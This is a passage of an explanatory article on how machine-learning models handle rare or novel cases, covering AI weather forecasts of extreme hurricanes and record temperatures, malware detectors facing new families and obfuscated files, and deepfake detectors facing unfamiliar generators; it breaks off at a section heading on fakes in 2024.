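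In 2023, for example, Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 85 miles per hour in 24 hours. Models trained on the full set and on the random control predicted this strengthening about a day late, but almost all their forecasts eventually put Lee's pressure below 970 hPa. The models trained without strong cyclones predicted that Lee would weaken at first and then recover slowly. None of their forecasts put its pressure below 980 hPa in five days.

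The other storms followed the same pattern. When a forecast began a day before the storm crossed 988 hPa, the models trained without strong cyclones had some skill for the first day. Then the predicted strengthening slowed sharply, and pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When a forecast began a day after the crossing, they predicted that the storm would weaken back towards the range in their training data. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable and was about to break down.

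The random control did about as well as the full set, so having a quarter less data did not cause the failed forecasts. Nothing in those forecasts indicated an error, because they predicted a plausible Category 3 storm when a Category 5 storm was coming. Sun and colleagues call this a false negative and the worst kind of error for people deciding whether to evacuate.

A developer who checked only standard scores would have missed the weakness. The models trained without strong cyclones matched the others on average error, both globally and in the tropics, and on Category 1 and 2 storms. They also predicted the paths of Category 5 storms about as well. Large-scale winds mostly determine a cyclone's path, and those winds are not rare.

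### Why some strong storms helped and others did not

The training set without strong tropical cyclones still contained many storms with pressure below 988 hPa, because the team had removed such samples only when the low pressure was in the tropics. Mid-latitude storms, such as winter storms over the North Atlantic, often reach pressures that low, but training on them did not help the models forecast strong hurricanes.

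Sun and colleagues attribute this to differences in how the storms work. Heat from condensing water vapor drives a tropical cyclone, and its strongest winds blow close to the center. Mid-latitude storms get their energy from temperature differences between large air masses and have a different wind pattern. In the tropics, wind speed rises steadily as pressure falls, but the link is much looser in the middle latitudes, where low pressure often comes with light winds. Training data from mid-latitude storms therefore included the pressure values but not the combination of pressure, wind and heat that makes a hurricane intensify.

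Training on strong cyclones from other oceans did help. Models trained without strong western Pacific storms predicted that every Category 5 storm tested there would intensify, and many of their forecasts put the pressure well below 970 hPa. For three of the 13 storms, they did about as well as models trained on the full data. Models trained without strong North Atlantic storms did similarly well in the Atlantic. This surprised the team, because the input data indirectly identify the location, so a model could have learned separate rules for each ocean. The remaining gap with the full-data models may come from having fewer strong cyclones to learn from. About half of the data removed to make the set without any strong cyclones came from the western Pacific, and only 9% came from the North Atlantic.

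Whether training data covers a storm therefore depends more on how the storm develops than on where it occurs or how extreme a single measurement is. Similarly, image models recognized some drawings of dogs after training only on photographs. A team that counted low-pressure samples would have concluded that the weather models were ready for Category 5 hurricanes.

Could a better grasp of physics make up for the missing storms? The team checked one relationship that real cyclones approximately obey above the layer of air near the ground:

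g · ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + f · V

Here r is the distance from the storm's center, V is the wind speed around it, Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, g is gravity and f measures the effect of the Earth's rotation. The left side is the inward push from the pressure difference, and the right side is the outward push from the circling wind and the rotation. Within about 200 km of the center, forecasts from the full-data models violated this balance about as much as those from the models trained without strong cyclones. Yet the full-data models predicted Category 5 storms fairly well. The lack of strong cyclones in training therefore explains the failure better than the violated balance does, and enforcing the balance might not fix it.

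Sun and colleagues tested only FourCastNet, a 2022 model they chose partly because newer ones cost much more to train. They expect the same weakness in other AI weather models, which learn in a similar way. They also note that models may be able to learn some other kinds of extreme weather from weaker examples.

Another removal test had a more encouraging result. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes StormGen, a model that generates artificial rainstorms for estimating flood risk. Its developers removed the 96 storm windows with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity from the training data, including Hurricane Harvey. StormGen then generated 32 versions of each missing storm from its initial rainfall, and many of them fell in the excluded range. But the developers had instructed it to produce an extreme type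 of storm. A forecasting model has to predict without such an instruction that an ordinary-looking storm is about to become extreme, which FourCastNet failed to do. The training data may also have included storms as long or as intense as some of the missing ones, though not both at once.

### A dispute over record-breaking weather

The removal experiment used one model and one kind of storm. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, instead looked for naturally occurring cases beyond the training data. For each quarter-degree grid cell on land and each calendar month, they found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind in ERA5 for 1979–2017. Any later value beyond these extremes counted as a record. There were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020 alone,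 although a single heatwave could set records in many neighboring cells.

In a comparison with HRES, ECMWF's main physics-based forecast, the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi had smaller wind errors over all weather. GraphCast and FuXi also had smaller temperature errors. But HRES did better on record heat, cold and wind at almost every forecast length. Results for 2018 were similar.

The AI models also predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme the actual records were. The underestimate grew almost in proportion to how far the weather exceeded the old record. Zhang and colleagues inferred that AI forecasts have a soft ceiling near the most extreme value in the training data. Physical equations have no such ceiling. The AI models tended to miss the same events, perhaps because they had learned from the same data.

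### How choosing extreme cases affects the comparison

Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) dispute that inference in *Beyond the record*. GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi are deterministic, meaning that they give one value for each place and time. They are trained to minimize squared error, and the forecast that minimizes expected squared error is the average of all possible outcomes. That average is necessarily milder than the most extreme outcomes. If researchers keep only the cases where an extreme outcome occurred, even a perfect average will look too low.

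A simple example shows the size of the effect. Suppose the true range of outcomes follows a normal distribution and the forecast is exactly its mean. Over all cases, the forecast has no bias. Now keep only the outcomes above some cutoff. In standard deviations, the results are:

| Cutoff above the forecast | Average outcome in the cases kept |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 above the forecast |
| 1 | 1.53 above |
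| 2 | 2.37 above |
| 3 | 3.28 above |

With a cutoff of two standard deviations, the ideal forecast therefore looks about 2.4 standard deviations too low. If the mean is 35 °C and the standard deviation is 2 °C, the cutoff keeps only cases above 39 °C. These average about 39.7 °C, so the forecast appears 4.7 degrees too low. The apparent error also rises almost in a straight line as the cutoff increases, much like the pattern that Zhang and colleagues read as a ceiling. Van Velthoven and colleagues prove more generally that, for given forecast information, raising the cutoff never reduces the apparent shortfall.

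Scoring forecasts only on record-breaking days favors HRES, which calculates one possible future in detail instead of averaging over many. A single run sometimes overshoots, but overshoots on other days don't lower its score. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma, because a forecaster who constantly predicts disaster does well when only disasters are scored.

Zhang and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They also compared the models on cases where both HRES and a version of GraphCast had forecast a record, so the selection did not depend on what happened later, and HRES still did better. HRES also did better when they plotted precision against recall, which takes false alarms into account.

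The choice of reference data affects these checks as well. Nobody measures the temperature in every grid cell, so researchers compare forecasts with a reconstruction. Zhang and colleagues followed the usual convention, which measures AI models trained on ERA5 against ERA5 and HRES against ECMWF's operational analysis, the estimate of current weather from which HRES starts. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid and measured both models against both references. These are the typical errors on records two days ahead, with ERA5 deciding which cases were records:

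| | Against ERA5 | Against the operational analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Heat, HRES | 2.27 °C | 0.87 °C |
| Heat, GraphCast | 1.42 °C | 1.40 °C |
| Wind, HRES | 1.35 m/s | 1.16 m/s |
| Wind, GraphCast | 1.59 m/s | 1.51 m/s |

For heat, the choice of reference determines which model wins. The usual convention would compare GraphCast's 1.42 °C with 0.87 °C for HRES, which favors HRES. For wind, HRES wins with either reference. Zhang and colleagues also ran a comparison with the operational analysis as the only reference, using a version of GraphCast that its developers had tuned on such analyses, and HRES won again. The choice of reference therefore doesn't explain their whole result, but its effect on the heat scores weakens the case for a general ceiling on temperature.

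Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, avoided the selection effect in a different way. They used the same statistical procedure to convert each model's single-valued forecasts into probabilities, so that a consistent tendency to predict mild values no longer mattered. They then scored the probabilities on extreme outcomes, including false alarms. In most settings, GraphCast and FuXi carried more information about extremes than HRES, even at record-breaking thresholds. However, they fitted and scored the probabilities on the same year of data, so a forecaster who used the procedure on future weather might gain less.

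### Forecasts that give a range of outcomes

Newer AI systems are probabilistic. They produce an ensemble, a set of perhaps 50 forecasts for the same day, and the share of forecasts that exceed a record is the estimated probability that it will be broken. ECMWF's physics-based system also produces an ensemble, so researchers can compare the two approaches directly. Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI systems against it on 2022 weather over land: ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast, Google's WeatherNext 2 and GenCast-mini, a small version of an earlier Google model.

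Their main score considers only the part of the forecast beyond the old record. Write u for the record, x for the actual outcome and F(z) for the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most z. The score for a high record is

∫ from u to ∞ of [F(z) − 1(x ≤ z)]² dz,

where 1(x ≤ z) equals 1 if x is at most z and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. Suppose the record is 40 °C and a forecast gives a 30% chance of 42 °C and a 70% chance of something below the record. If the day stays below 40 °C, the score is 0.3² × 2 = 0.18. If it reaches 42 °C, the score is 0.7² × 2 = 0.98. Raising the forecast chance to 60% would lower the second score to 0.32 but increase the first to 0.72. Over many days, the best strategy is to give the true probability, and exaggeration does not pay.

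In two-day forecasts, the four AI systems scored 18.0% to 34.4% better than the physics-based ensemble on record heat and 33.7% to 40.6% better on record cold. In ten-day forecasts, the advantage shrank to 1.9% to 10.1% for heat and 8.9% to 16.8% for cold. For wind in two-day forecasts, three of the systems did 16% to 19% better, but GenCast-mini did 29% worse. WeatherNext 2 and U-Cast lost their advantage on the most extreme winds in longer forecasts.

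The team then raised the threshold to two local standard deviations beyond the old record, and the advantage for heat forecasts two days ahead grew to between 55% and 62%. Van Velthoven and colleagues give several reasons for caution about treating this as evidence against a ceiling. Only 28 cases of heat passed the threshold. Each case is one grid cell at one time, so neighboring cases may belong to the same heatwave. On those 28 cases, WeatherNext 2's error was 17.9% larger than the physics-based ensemble's by an ordinary version of the score. Its overall advantage came from days when no such heat occurred. The physics-based ensemble had predicted heat this extreme about eight times as often as it happened.

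Even at the ordinary record threshold, about 99% of the heat gain for WeatherNext 2 came from fewer or weaker false alarms, compared with 54% to 58% for the other three systems. Fewer false alarms are valuable in a warning system, as the base-rate calculations for security detectors showed, but they are not evidence that a model can predict an unprecedented event when one is coming. The cold results are better evidence of that, because at two standard deviations beyond the old record, all four systems did better on the cold events that occurred.

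The results also depended on the reference data. When the team used the operational analysis instead of ERA5, the three systems trained only on ERA5 generally did worse than the physics-based ensemble on heat just above the record, though they mostly did better again at more extreme thresholds. Because the old records came from ERA5, the comparison may also have penalized the physics-based ensemble for having a slightly different climate.

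Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, reached a similar conclusion about heat using a finer grid and a partly different set of models. In 2022, 39% to 45% of record temperatures were higher than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. A standard statistical correction, fitted to forecasts from earlier years, reduced the physics-based ensemble's share to 9% to 16%, so most of its excess misses came from errors that forecasters already know how to correct. The AI systems still beat the corrected ensemble on scores that also count false alarms.

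To rely less on reconstructed weather, Wessel and colleagues checked the forecasts against thermometers at 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2's record probabilities were more accurate than those of the uncorrected physics-based ensemble, by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours. But WeatherNext 2 missed many more records in this check than in the one against reconstructed weather. About half of the station records were above all of its forecasts, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble. A grid cell averages over an area and smooths out some of the local peaks that a thermometer records.

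### Why the findings can be compatible

These studies all define a record locally. In July 2022 the United Kingdom reached 40 °C for the first time, and London, Paris and Brussels all exceeded their local records from 1979–2017. Such temperatures are common in southern Spain, and a global model's training data include many hot, dry air masses. A local record can therefore resemble weather that the training data cover well. Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern with hurricanes. Their models failed when the training data contained no strong storms from any tropical ocean, but not when strong storms were removed from only one ocean.

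*Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) describes a study of the 2024 downpour in Dubai, which brought roughly twice the highest rainfall in the region's training data. GraphCast and AIFS, ECMWF's AI model, forecast it up to eight days ahead. The study attributes this success to the models' training on similar events in other regions, and calls the transfer "translocation". The security equivalent would be an attack that is new to one company but appears in another company's records.

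The selection effect cannot explain the hurricane result. Sun and colleagues chose the test storms because they were extreme, which may account for some of the mild bias in all their models. But they trained every model with the same objective and tested it on the same 20 storms against the same reference. The selection effect therefore applies equally to all the models, yet only those trained without strong cyclones failed.

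The dispute over records therefore does not undermine the removal experiment, but the experiment also does not establish that AI models fail on local records. Wessel and colleagues likewise write that their results do not rule out limits on extrapolation, and that it remains open whether AI models can forecast tropical cyclones or extreme rain beyond the historical record. They recommend more experiments that remove extreme events from the training data. FourCastNet is deterministic. Repeating the test with a probabilistic system would show whether it gives at least a small probability to a storm stronger than any in its training data.

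### Hurricane forecasting in 2025 and 2026

The US National Hurricane Center began using AI models in its daily work in June 2025. That year's Atlantic season had only five hurricanes, but three reached Category 5, the second-highest number on record. In the center's *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind's model was the only one to beat the official forecasts of storm paths from 12 to 72 hours ahead, by a small margin. The comparison leaves out the first two storms, for which the model was not available. The model was also especially strong in the eastern Pacific from two to five days ahead.

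The DeepMind model's lead grew in 2026. WPLG Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that, in data through September 6, the model's five-day path forecasts were as much as 30% more accurate than the official ones. According to Google DeepMind (2026), its three-day forecasts are on average as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts, a gain of one day. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) recounts that when Hurricane Isaias formed in October, conventional models first pointed to southeastern Louisiana, while the DeepMind model pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start. Isaias made landfall in the western Panhandle as a Category 2 storm.

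Predicting a storm's strength has been harder. In the Atlantic, the center's official strength errors for 2025 were above the five-year average, partly because many storms intensified rapidly, meaning their wind speed rose by at least 35 miles per hour within a day. In the eastern Pacific, the errors were below average. In both regions, forecasters predicted rapid intensification better than the models did. The clearest example is Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica as a Category 5 storm that October. According to slides from NOAA, the center's parent agency, the DeepMind model predicted Melissa's path best. But in *Atlantic Hurricane Season Closes Near Normal*, the center's director told WeatherNation that the official forecasts of Melissa's strength beat every model at nearly every forecast length. Forecasters gave almost three days' notice of a Category 5 landfall.

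AI models also differ greatly in how well they predict storm strength. ECMWF's AI model predicted storm paths well in 2025 but underestimated strength so badly that it did worse than a simple forecast from past averages, according to WPLG Local 10. In August 2026 ECMWF introduced a correction to the model's output, which cut the strength errors to about a third of their original size when applied to the 2025 storms. Such a large improvement without retraining suggests that much of the information was already in the forecasts and that missing training examples were not the main problem. The DeepMind model had no comparable weakness in 2026, when it roughly matched the official strength forecasts.

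The operational results for these storms show that AI models can handle rare storms well when their training data include comparable ones. DeepMind trained WeatherNext 2 first on ERA5, which contains decades of strong hurricanes from several oceans, so Category 5 storms are rare in its data but not absent. The results therefore don't test what Sun and colleagues tested, and they provide little information about how a model would handle a storm stronger than any in the archive.

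Specialists at the hurricane center still decide how to combine the models. Dan Brown, the center's operations chief, said in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that individual models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next. The DeepMind model did so with Hurricane Lowell near Hawaii in September 2026, although its path forecasts for that storm were the most accurate overall. The official forecast shifted more gradually, which makes it easier for local authorities to plan an evacuation. Specialists also examine live aircraft and satellite data to determine a storm's current structure, which Brown said an algorithm showing the probability of a track does not do.

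## Malware detectors on new malware families

Malware developers change their programs to get past detectors, and also for ordinary reasons, such as a new version of Android. Large malware collections record when each file appeared, so researchers can train a detector on older files, test it on later ones and measure how much malware it misses.

### From a file to a score

A static detector examines a file without running it. It first turns the file into features, which are measurements that a model can compare across files. For Android apps, researchers often use DREBIN features, which record the permissions an app requests, the system functions its code calls and the web addresses it contains. *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) found about 9.7 million different features of this kind in a large collection of apps. It dropped those that hardly varied and kept 4,561, so each app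 became a list of 4,561 ones and zeros. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) describes each Windows program with 2,568 numbers, which cover its size, the frequency of each byte value, the functions it imports and its digital signature.

Both teams trained detectors with LightGBM, a program that builds a long series of decision trees. A tree asks questions about a file's features, such as whether an app can send text messages, until the file reaches an endpoint with a number attached. Each new tree corrects errors that the earlier ones left. The detector adds up the numbers from all the trees and converts the total s into a score between 0 and 1:

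score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

A total of 2 gives a score of 0.88, and a total of −3 gives 0.05. The detector flags files that score above a chosen threshold.

A malware family is a group of malicious programs that share code or behavior, usually because they come from the same writers or the same kit. Malware writers release many variants of a family, and a detector trained on one variant can often catch the others.

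The labels in these collections come from VirusTotal, a service that scans files with about 70 antivirus products. Haque and colleagues labeled an app malicious if at least four products flagged it and harmless if none did, and discarded the rest. Joyce and colleagues required five unrelated products to flag a file and used scans from at least 30 days after it first appeared. Discarding the doubtful files makes the tests easier. Malware that every product still misses is labeled harmless, so these tests cannot measure failures on the best-hidden threats.

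### Tests that follow the order of time

Malware researchers used to split their files into training and test sets at random. A random split usually puts some variants of every family in the training set, but a deployed detector also has to classify families that appeared after it was trained. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) measured how much random splitting had inflated published results. They collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious, which they considered a realistic share. They tested DREBIN and MaMaDroid, a detector that models the calls between an app's functions.

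Their main measure was the F1 score, which is high only if precision and recall are both high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Here are the scores with the same share of malware in training and testing:

| Test | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Random split, 90% malware | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Random split, 10% malware | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015–2016, 90% malware | 0.94 | 0.96 |
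| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015–2016, 10% malware | 0.58 | 0.32 |

The detectors' decline over two years is visible only when the test set has a realistic share of malware. When 90% of the files are malware, both detectors seem to withstand the change, but a detector that flagged every file in that test would have an F1 of 0.95, with a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 1.

Pendlebury and colleagues proposed three rules for such tests. First, every training file must be older than every test file. Second, the malicious and harmless files in each test period must come from the same dates. Otherwise, a detector can score well by recognizing newer system functions, much as the classifier in Arp and colleagues' experiment recognized an app store. Third, the test set must contain a realistic share of malware.

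They also introduced a measure called area under time, which averages a detector's performance over successive periods. If f(k) is the score in period k and there are N periods,

AUT = 1/(N − 1) × Σ [f(k) + f(k+1)] / 2,

where the sum runs from k = 1 to N − 1. Monthly F1 scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 give (0.80 + 0.55)/2 = 0.675. Over 24 months, DREBIN's area under time was 0.58, MaMaDroid's was 0.32, and a neural network using DREBIN's features reached 0.64. The scores in the detectors' original papers would have put MaMaDroid first.

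Area under time gives every period the same weight, however few files it contains. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this problem with an example in which a period with two files and an F1 of 0 is followed by one with 100 files and an F1 of 0.8. Area under time is 0.4, but weighting each F1 by the number of files gives 0.78.

Ponte and colleagues used the weighted version to compare 30 Windows detectors, all trained on files from 2017 or earlier. The best one, which uses boosted trees and hand-designed features, had an F1 of 0.99 on held-out files from the training collection and 0.78 on files from 2019 to 2022. MalConv, a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes, fell from 0.99 to 0.52. The later files came from a different collection, so age may not account for the whole drop. The team dated the later files by their internal timestamps, which malware authors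 can fake. The scores of the best six detectors rose and fell from one period to the next without a steady decline.

### Twelve years of Android apps

The LAMDA collection covers a much longer period. It contains 1,008,381 Android apps from 2013 to 2025, except 2015, and 369,906 of them are malicious. Haque and colleagues trained detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014, holding back the last month of each year as a baseline test. LightGBM did best on that baseline:

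| Test apps | F1 | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last months of 2013 and 2014 | 97.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 59.5% | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 47.2% | 64.1% | 1.3% |

Three other kinds of model missed between 64% and 70% of the malware from 2018–2025. The baseline is slightly too favorable because the test apps from December 2013 are older than half of the training data, but this could explain only a small part of such a large gap.

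The results behind these averages vary widely from year to year. For 2016–2017, the share of missed malware had a standard deviation of 31 percentage points. With only two years in the average, this implies that LightGBM missed roughly 20% of the malware in 2016 and 80% in 2017. In their ICLR presentation of the work, Haque and colleagues (2026) cited an F1 of 26% on data from 2017. Scores recovered somewhat in 2019–2022 and fell sharply again between 2023 and 2024. A detector's age is therefore a poor predictor of its performance in a particular year.

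Part of the decline in F1 comes from the changing ratio of malicious to harmless apps. The collection has 45,134 malicious apps from 2016 but only 794 from 2024 and 23 from 2025, alongside 44,640 harmless apps from 2025. At the average false positive rate for 2018–2025, a detector that caught all 23 would also flag about 580 harmless apps, so its F1 would be about 7%. Haque and colleagues averaged over years, so 2025 counts as much as 2020, which has 46,355 malicious apps. The share of missed malware is better evidence of decline because it does not depend on this ratio. However, the 2025 figure is based on only 23 malicious apps.

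The threshold also contributed to the missed malware in 2018–2025. LightGBM's ROC AUC, which does not depend on a threshold, fell from 0.996 on the baseline to 0.74 for 2016–2017 but was 0.78 for 2018–2025. The detector was therefore no worse at ranking malware above harmless apps in the later period, even though it missed more. It also flagged fewer harmless apps, so a lower threshold would have caught some of the missed malware but raised more false alarms.

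The measured decline also depends on the dataset. Haque and colleagues ran a similar test on API Graph, an older set of Android apps from 2012 to 2018. LightGBM's F1 fell from 86.0% to 66.8% in the first later period, then stayed close to that level, at 68.2%. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) report less pronounced drift for Windows and PDF malware than for Android in an extended version of *TESSERACT*.

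### New families without a long gap in time

Over several years, new families appear, old ones change and harmless software changes too, so LAMDA cannot isolate the effect of new families. EMBER2024 comes closer, because it covers a short period. It contains more than 3.2 million files in six formats, including Windows programs, Android apps and PDFs, which Joyce and colleagues collected over 64 weeks from September 2023. They trained LightGBM on the first 52 weeks and tested it on the remaining 12. They then repeated the test with the same 303,000 harmless files and two special groups of malware:

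| Malicious files in the test | Number | Share of test files | PR AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All malware from the last 12 weeks | 303,000 | 50% | 0.997 |
| 75 families absent from the training set | 2,709 | 0.9% | 0.899 |
| Files that every antivirus product first missed | 6,315 | 2.0% | 0.572 |

The first result shows that a few weeks' delay did little harm when most of the malware belonged to known families. Joyce and colleagues take the second result as evidence that performance "clearly degrades" on new families. The PR AUC figures alone do not establish this, because PR AUC falls as malware becomes rarer. On the full test set, the detector caught 94.5% of malware at a false positive rate of 1%. At those rates, precision is 99% when half the files are malicious but only 46% when 0.9% are. PR AUC would have fallen even if the new families were no harder to detect than the old ones. A fair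 comparison would use 2,709 randomly chosen files from known families and the same harmless files.

The third group was harder to detect than the second, since its PR AUC is lower even though its share of malware is higher. But its files did not necessarily belong to new families. Joyce and colleagues chose them from all 64 weeks, including the training period, because antivirus products had missed them at first. The result therefore measures how well files evade detection. Even the 75 unseen families may include rare threats that existed before September 2023 but were missing from the sample.

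*Trident* (2026) reports that a boosted-tree detector using static features had a higher false negative rate on unseen malware families than on known ones. The paper also tests a set of rules about what a program does when it runs, combined with a language model. This method also did worse on unseen families than on known ones, but it missed fewer files from unseen families than the static detector did in 11 of 12 months. As new families grew to a larger share of the malware, the static detector's overall recall dropped below that of the rules. However, observing behavior requires running each file in an isolated test environment, and some malware crashes there or recognizes the environment and hides what it does.

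Good average results on new families can also hide complete failures on some of them. *VOLTRON* (2025) describes an Android detector that caught 95.2% of malware from families missing from its training data, with a false positive rate of 2.7%. But it caught none of the malware from 7 of the 54 test families.

### The long tail of families

Family sizes are extremely uneven. Joyce and colleagues identified 6,787 families in EMBER2024. The 12 largest account for 34% of the malware, while 3,124 families have five files or fewer. Those small families make up 46% of all families but contain at most 15,620 files, less than 1% of the malware.

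Small malware families are especially hard for a model to identify. Joyce and colleagues trained a model to distinguish 2,358 families. It identified the correct family for 68% of files, but its average recall was only 40% when every family was weighted equally. They attribute the gap mainly to a lack of training data for the smaller families.

For detection alone, a few examples of a family can be enough if it resembles others. *Phantomware* (2026) describes an experiment with MalConv on 57 families. For each family, the researchers trained the detector on about 44,500 malicious files, including five from that family and most of the rest from other families, and tested it on the family's ten newest files. It caught all ten for 34 families and missed between one and nine for the other 23. Since every family had five training examples, the differences must come from something else, such as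 how much a family has in common with the rest or how fast it changes.

LAMDA shows how quickly the tail can change. It includes 150,604 singletons, malicious apps that share a family with no other app in the collection. Singletons made up 4.5% of the malware from 2013–2014, so the Good–Turing formula, which assumes a fixed population, would have predicted that about 4.5% of further malware would belong to unseen types. But the population changed, and singletons alone made up 13% of the malware in 2016 and 42% in 2017.

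Some singletons may be apps that the naming software could not match to a known family, because Haque and colleagues also describe them as samples without a family label. Singletons also do not fully explain the missed malware, since their share rose to 84% in 2021, during a period when detection scores had partly recovered.

### Obfuscated files and files from other sources

Malware authors can obfuscate a program, hiding its features without changing what it does. A common method is packing, in which the author compresses or encrypts the program and adds a small piece of code that restores it when it runs. A static detector then finds mostly the features of the unpacking code. *Delphi Scanner* (2026) reports a recall gap of 5.1 percentage points between packed and unpacked variants for a detector based on imported functions. Haque and colleagues give an Android example, SoumniBot, which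 obfuscates its manifest, the file that lists an app's permissions and components and supplies many of DREBIN's features.

One response is to add obfuscated files to the training data. Vieira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) tested this with Windows programs in *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection*. They first trained detectors on two standard collections, EMBER and BODMAS. Their best LightGBM model caught 97.5% of malware from those collections at a 1% false positive rate. On ERMDS, which contains many obfuscated files, it caught 9.4% at the same rate, and its ROC AUC was 0.55, little better than guessing. Its F1 score on ERMDS was still 84%, but a detector can reach that by flagging nearly every file if most of the test files are malicious.

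Vieira and colleagues then added ERMDS to the training data. On a test set that combined all three collections, LightGBM's F1 was 98.1%, almost the same as the 98.3% it had scored on the first two. The paper gives no separate score for the obfuscated files. But ERMDS supplied about a tenth of the combined data, so if the test set had a similar mix, a detector that still failed on those files would have scored noticeably lower. The added examples therefore probably helped LightGBM detect obfuscated files of the same kind.

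Adding obfuscated examples to the training data improved detection of obfuscated malware but hurt performance on some other collections. On SOREL-20M, another large Windows collection, LightGBM's ROC AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.65, and the share of malware it caught at a 1% false positive rate fell from 35% to 6%. ROC AUC hardly changed on two smaller collections, TRITIUM and INFERNO. The loss also depended on the model, as the best ROC AUC that any model reached on SOREL-20M fell only from 0.95 to 0.85. Vieira and colleagues suggest that obfuscation spreads out the feature values within each class, which narrows the gap between malicious and harmless files.

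Even when trained without the obfuscated files, LightGBM caught far less malware in SOREL-20M than in its own test set. The files' age probably does not explain the gap, because SOREL-20M comes from roughly the same years as the training collections. Evidently, two companies can collect such different samples in the same period that a detector trained on one company's samples works badly on the other's. A test on later files from a new source therefore measures the combined effect of the later date and the new source.

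### What changes as malware evolves

*Combating Concept Drift with Explanatory Detection and Adaptation for Android Malware Classification* (2024) distinguishes drift between families, where new families appear or the shares of existing ones change, from drift within a family, where its developers release variants or start to obfuscate them. *TIF* (2025) reports that Dowgin, a family common in its training period, gradually disappeared from the test period while another, Artemis, emerged. Features also shifted within Airpush, which was present throughout. In LAMDA, only ten families appear in every year through 2024. Most, including Airpush, kept fairly similar features from year to year, but a few, such as Umpay, changed abruptly around 2017–2018.

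New malware could defeat an old detector in two ways. It might use functions, libraries or web addresses that the detector has no feature for, or it might use familiar features in new proportions and combinations. Chen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Is It Overkill?*, call the first feature-space drift and the second data-space drift, and they designed an experiment to separate them. They used about 311,000 Android apps from 2015 to 2021 and compared three detectors:

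- **No updates:** they trained the detector on the first three months of 2015 and never changed it.
- **Fixed features:** they retrained it every month on the latest three months of labeled apps but kept the 20,000 features they had selected in early 2015.
- **Updated features:** they retrained it in the same way but also selected a new set of 20,000 features each month.

The detector without updates got worse over time, while both retrained versions maintained high and almost identical F1 scores. In later years the version with fixed features did slightly better, even though the number of distinct features in the data grew from about 100,000 in the first three months to 3.6 million by the end of 2021. By then only about 2,100 of the original 20,000 features still appeared in any recent app, but those were enough to keep its F1 score high. Using a quarter of the training data, a different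 number of features or another type of model did not change the conclusion.

Chen and colleagues found the same with Windows programs from 2017 and 2018. Their explanation is that old features can capture new behavior. If ransomware starts writing to ten times as many files, a feature that counts writes already captures the change, and the model only needs to learn what the higher count means. They did not test whether the proportions or the combinations of old features matter more.

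Retraining supplied labeled examples of recent malware every month, so the result shows only that old features were sufficient to learn from those examples, not that an old detector can recognize new malware. Label quality mattered more than the choice of features. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues used DroidEvolver, which updates itself with its own verdicts instead of confirmed labels. Its F1 was around 0.6 to 0.7, compared with more than 0.8 when they supplied the correct labels. Adding new features helped only when the system relied on its own verdicts.

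## Deepfake detectors on new image and video generators

A deepfake is an image, video or recording that someone has generated or altered with AI. New generators are a problem for deepfake detectors much as new malware families are for malware detectors, but the developers' motives often differ. Companies that build generators want realistic output and may not consider detectors at all, but making the output more realistic can remove the evidence that detectors rely on.

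### Traces of a particular generator

A detector trains on real and fake examples and learns whatever separates them. Many generators enlarge a coarse picture in several steps, which can leave faint, regular patterns among the pixels. Generators with other designs leave different or weaker patterns. Yang, Goenawan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* that detectors therefore learn a shortcut, flagging images that carry the traces common in training and passing everything else as real. Training does not correct this shortcut as long as the fakes in the training set carry those traces.

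*SciFigDetect* (2026) reports a test of a detector called Effort on scientific figures from two generators, a GPT model and Google's Nano Banana. After training on one generator's figures, Effort caught 98% or 99% of that generator's figures but only 28% or 52% of the other's, depending on which generator it was trained on. Training on both raised the lower rates to 96% and 93%, but Effort could still have missed many figures from a third generator.

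Researchers had seen this earlier with still images. *GenImage* (2023) introduced a large collection of images from eight generators and trained a separate copy of a standard classifier on each generator's images. On images from Midjourney, a commercial generator, the eight copies averaged 59.0% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Assuming the copy trained on Midjourney images was almost always right, the other seven averaged about 53%.

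Some unfamiliar generators are harder for detectors than others. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) reports tests on 33 generators, none of which supplied training images for the retrained detectors. One retrained detector, B-Free, was right about 95% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.3, 94% on ERNIE, 76% on GPT-Image-2 and 63% on GPT-Image-1.5. It did better on GPT-Image-2 than on the older GPT-Image-1.5, so newer generators are not always harder to detect.

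### Fakes in circulation in 2024

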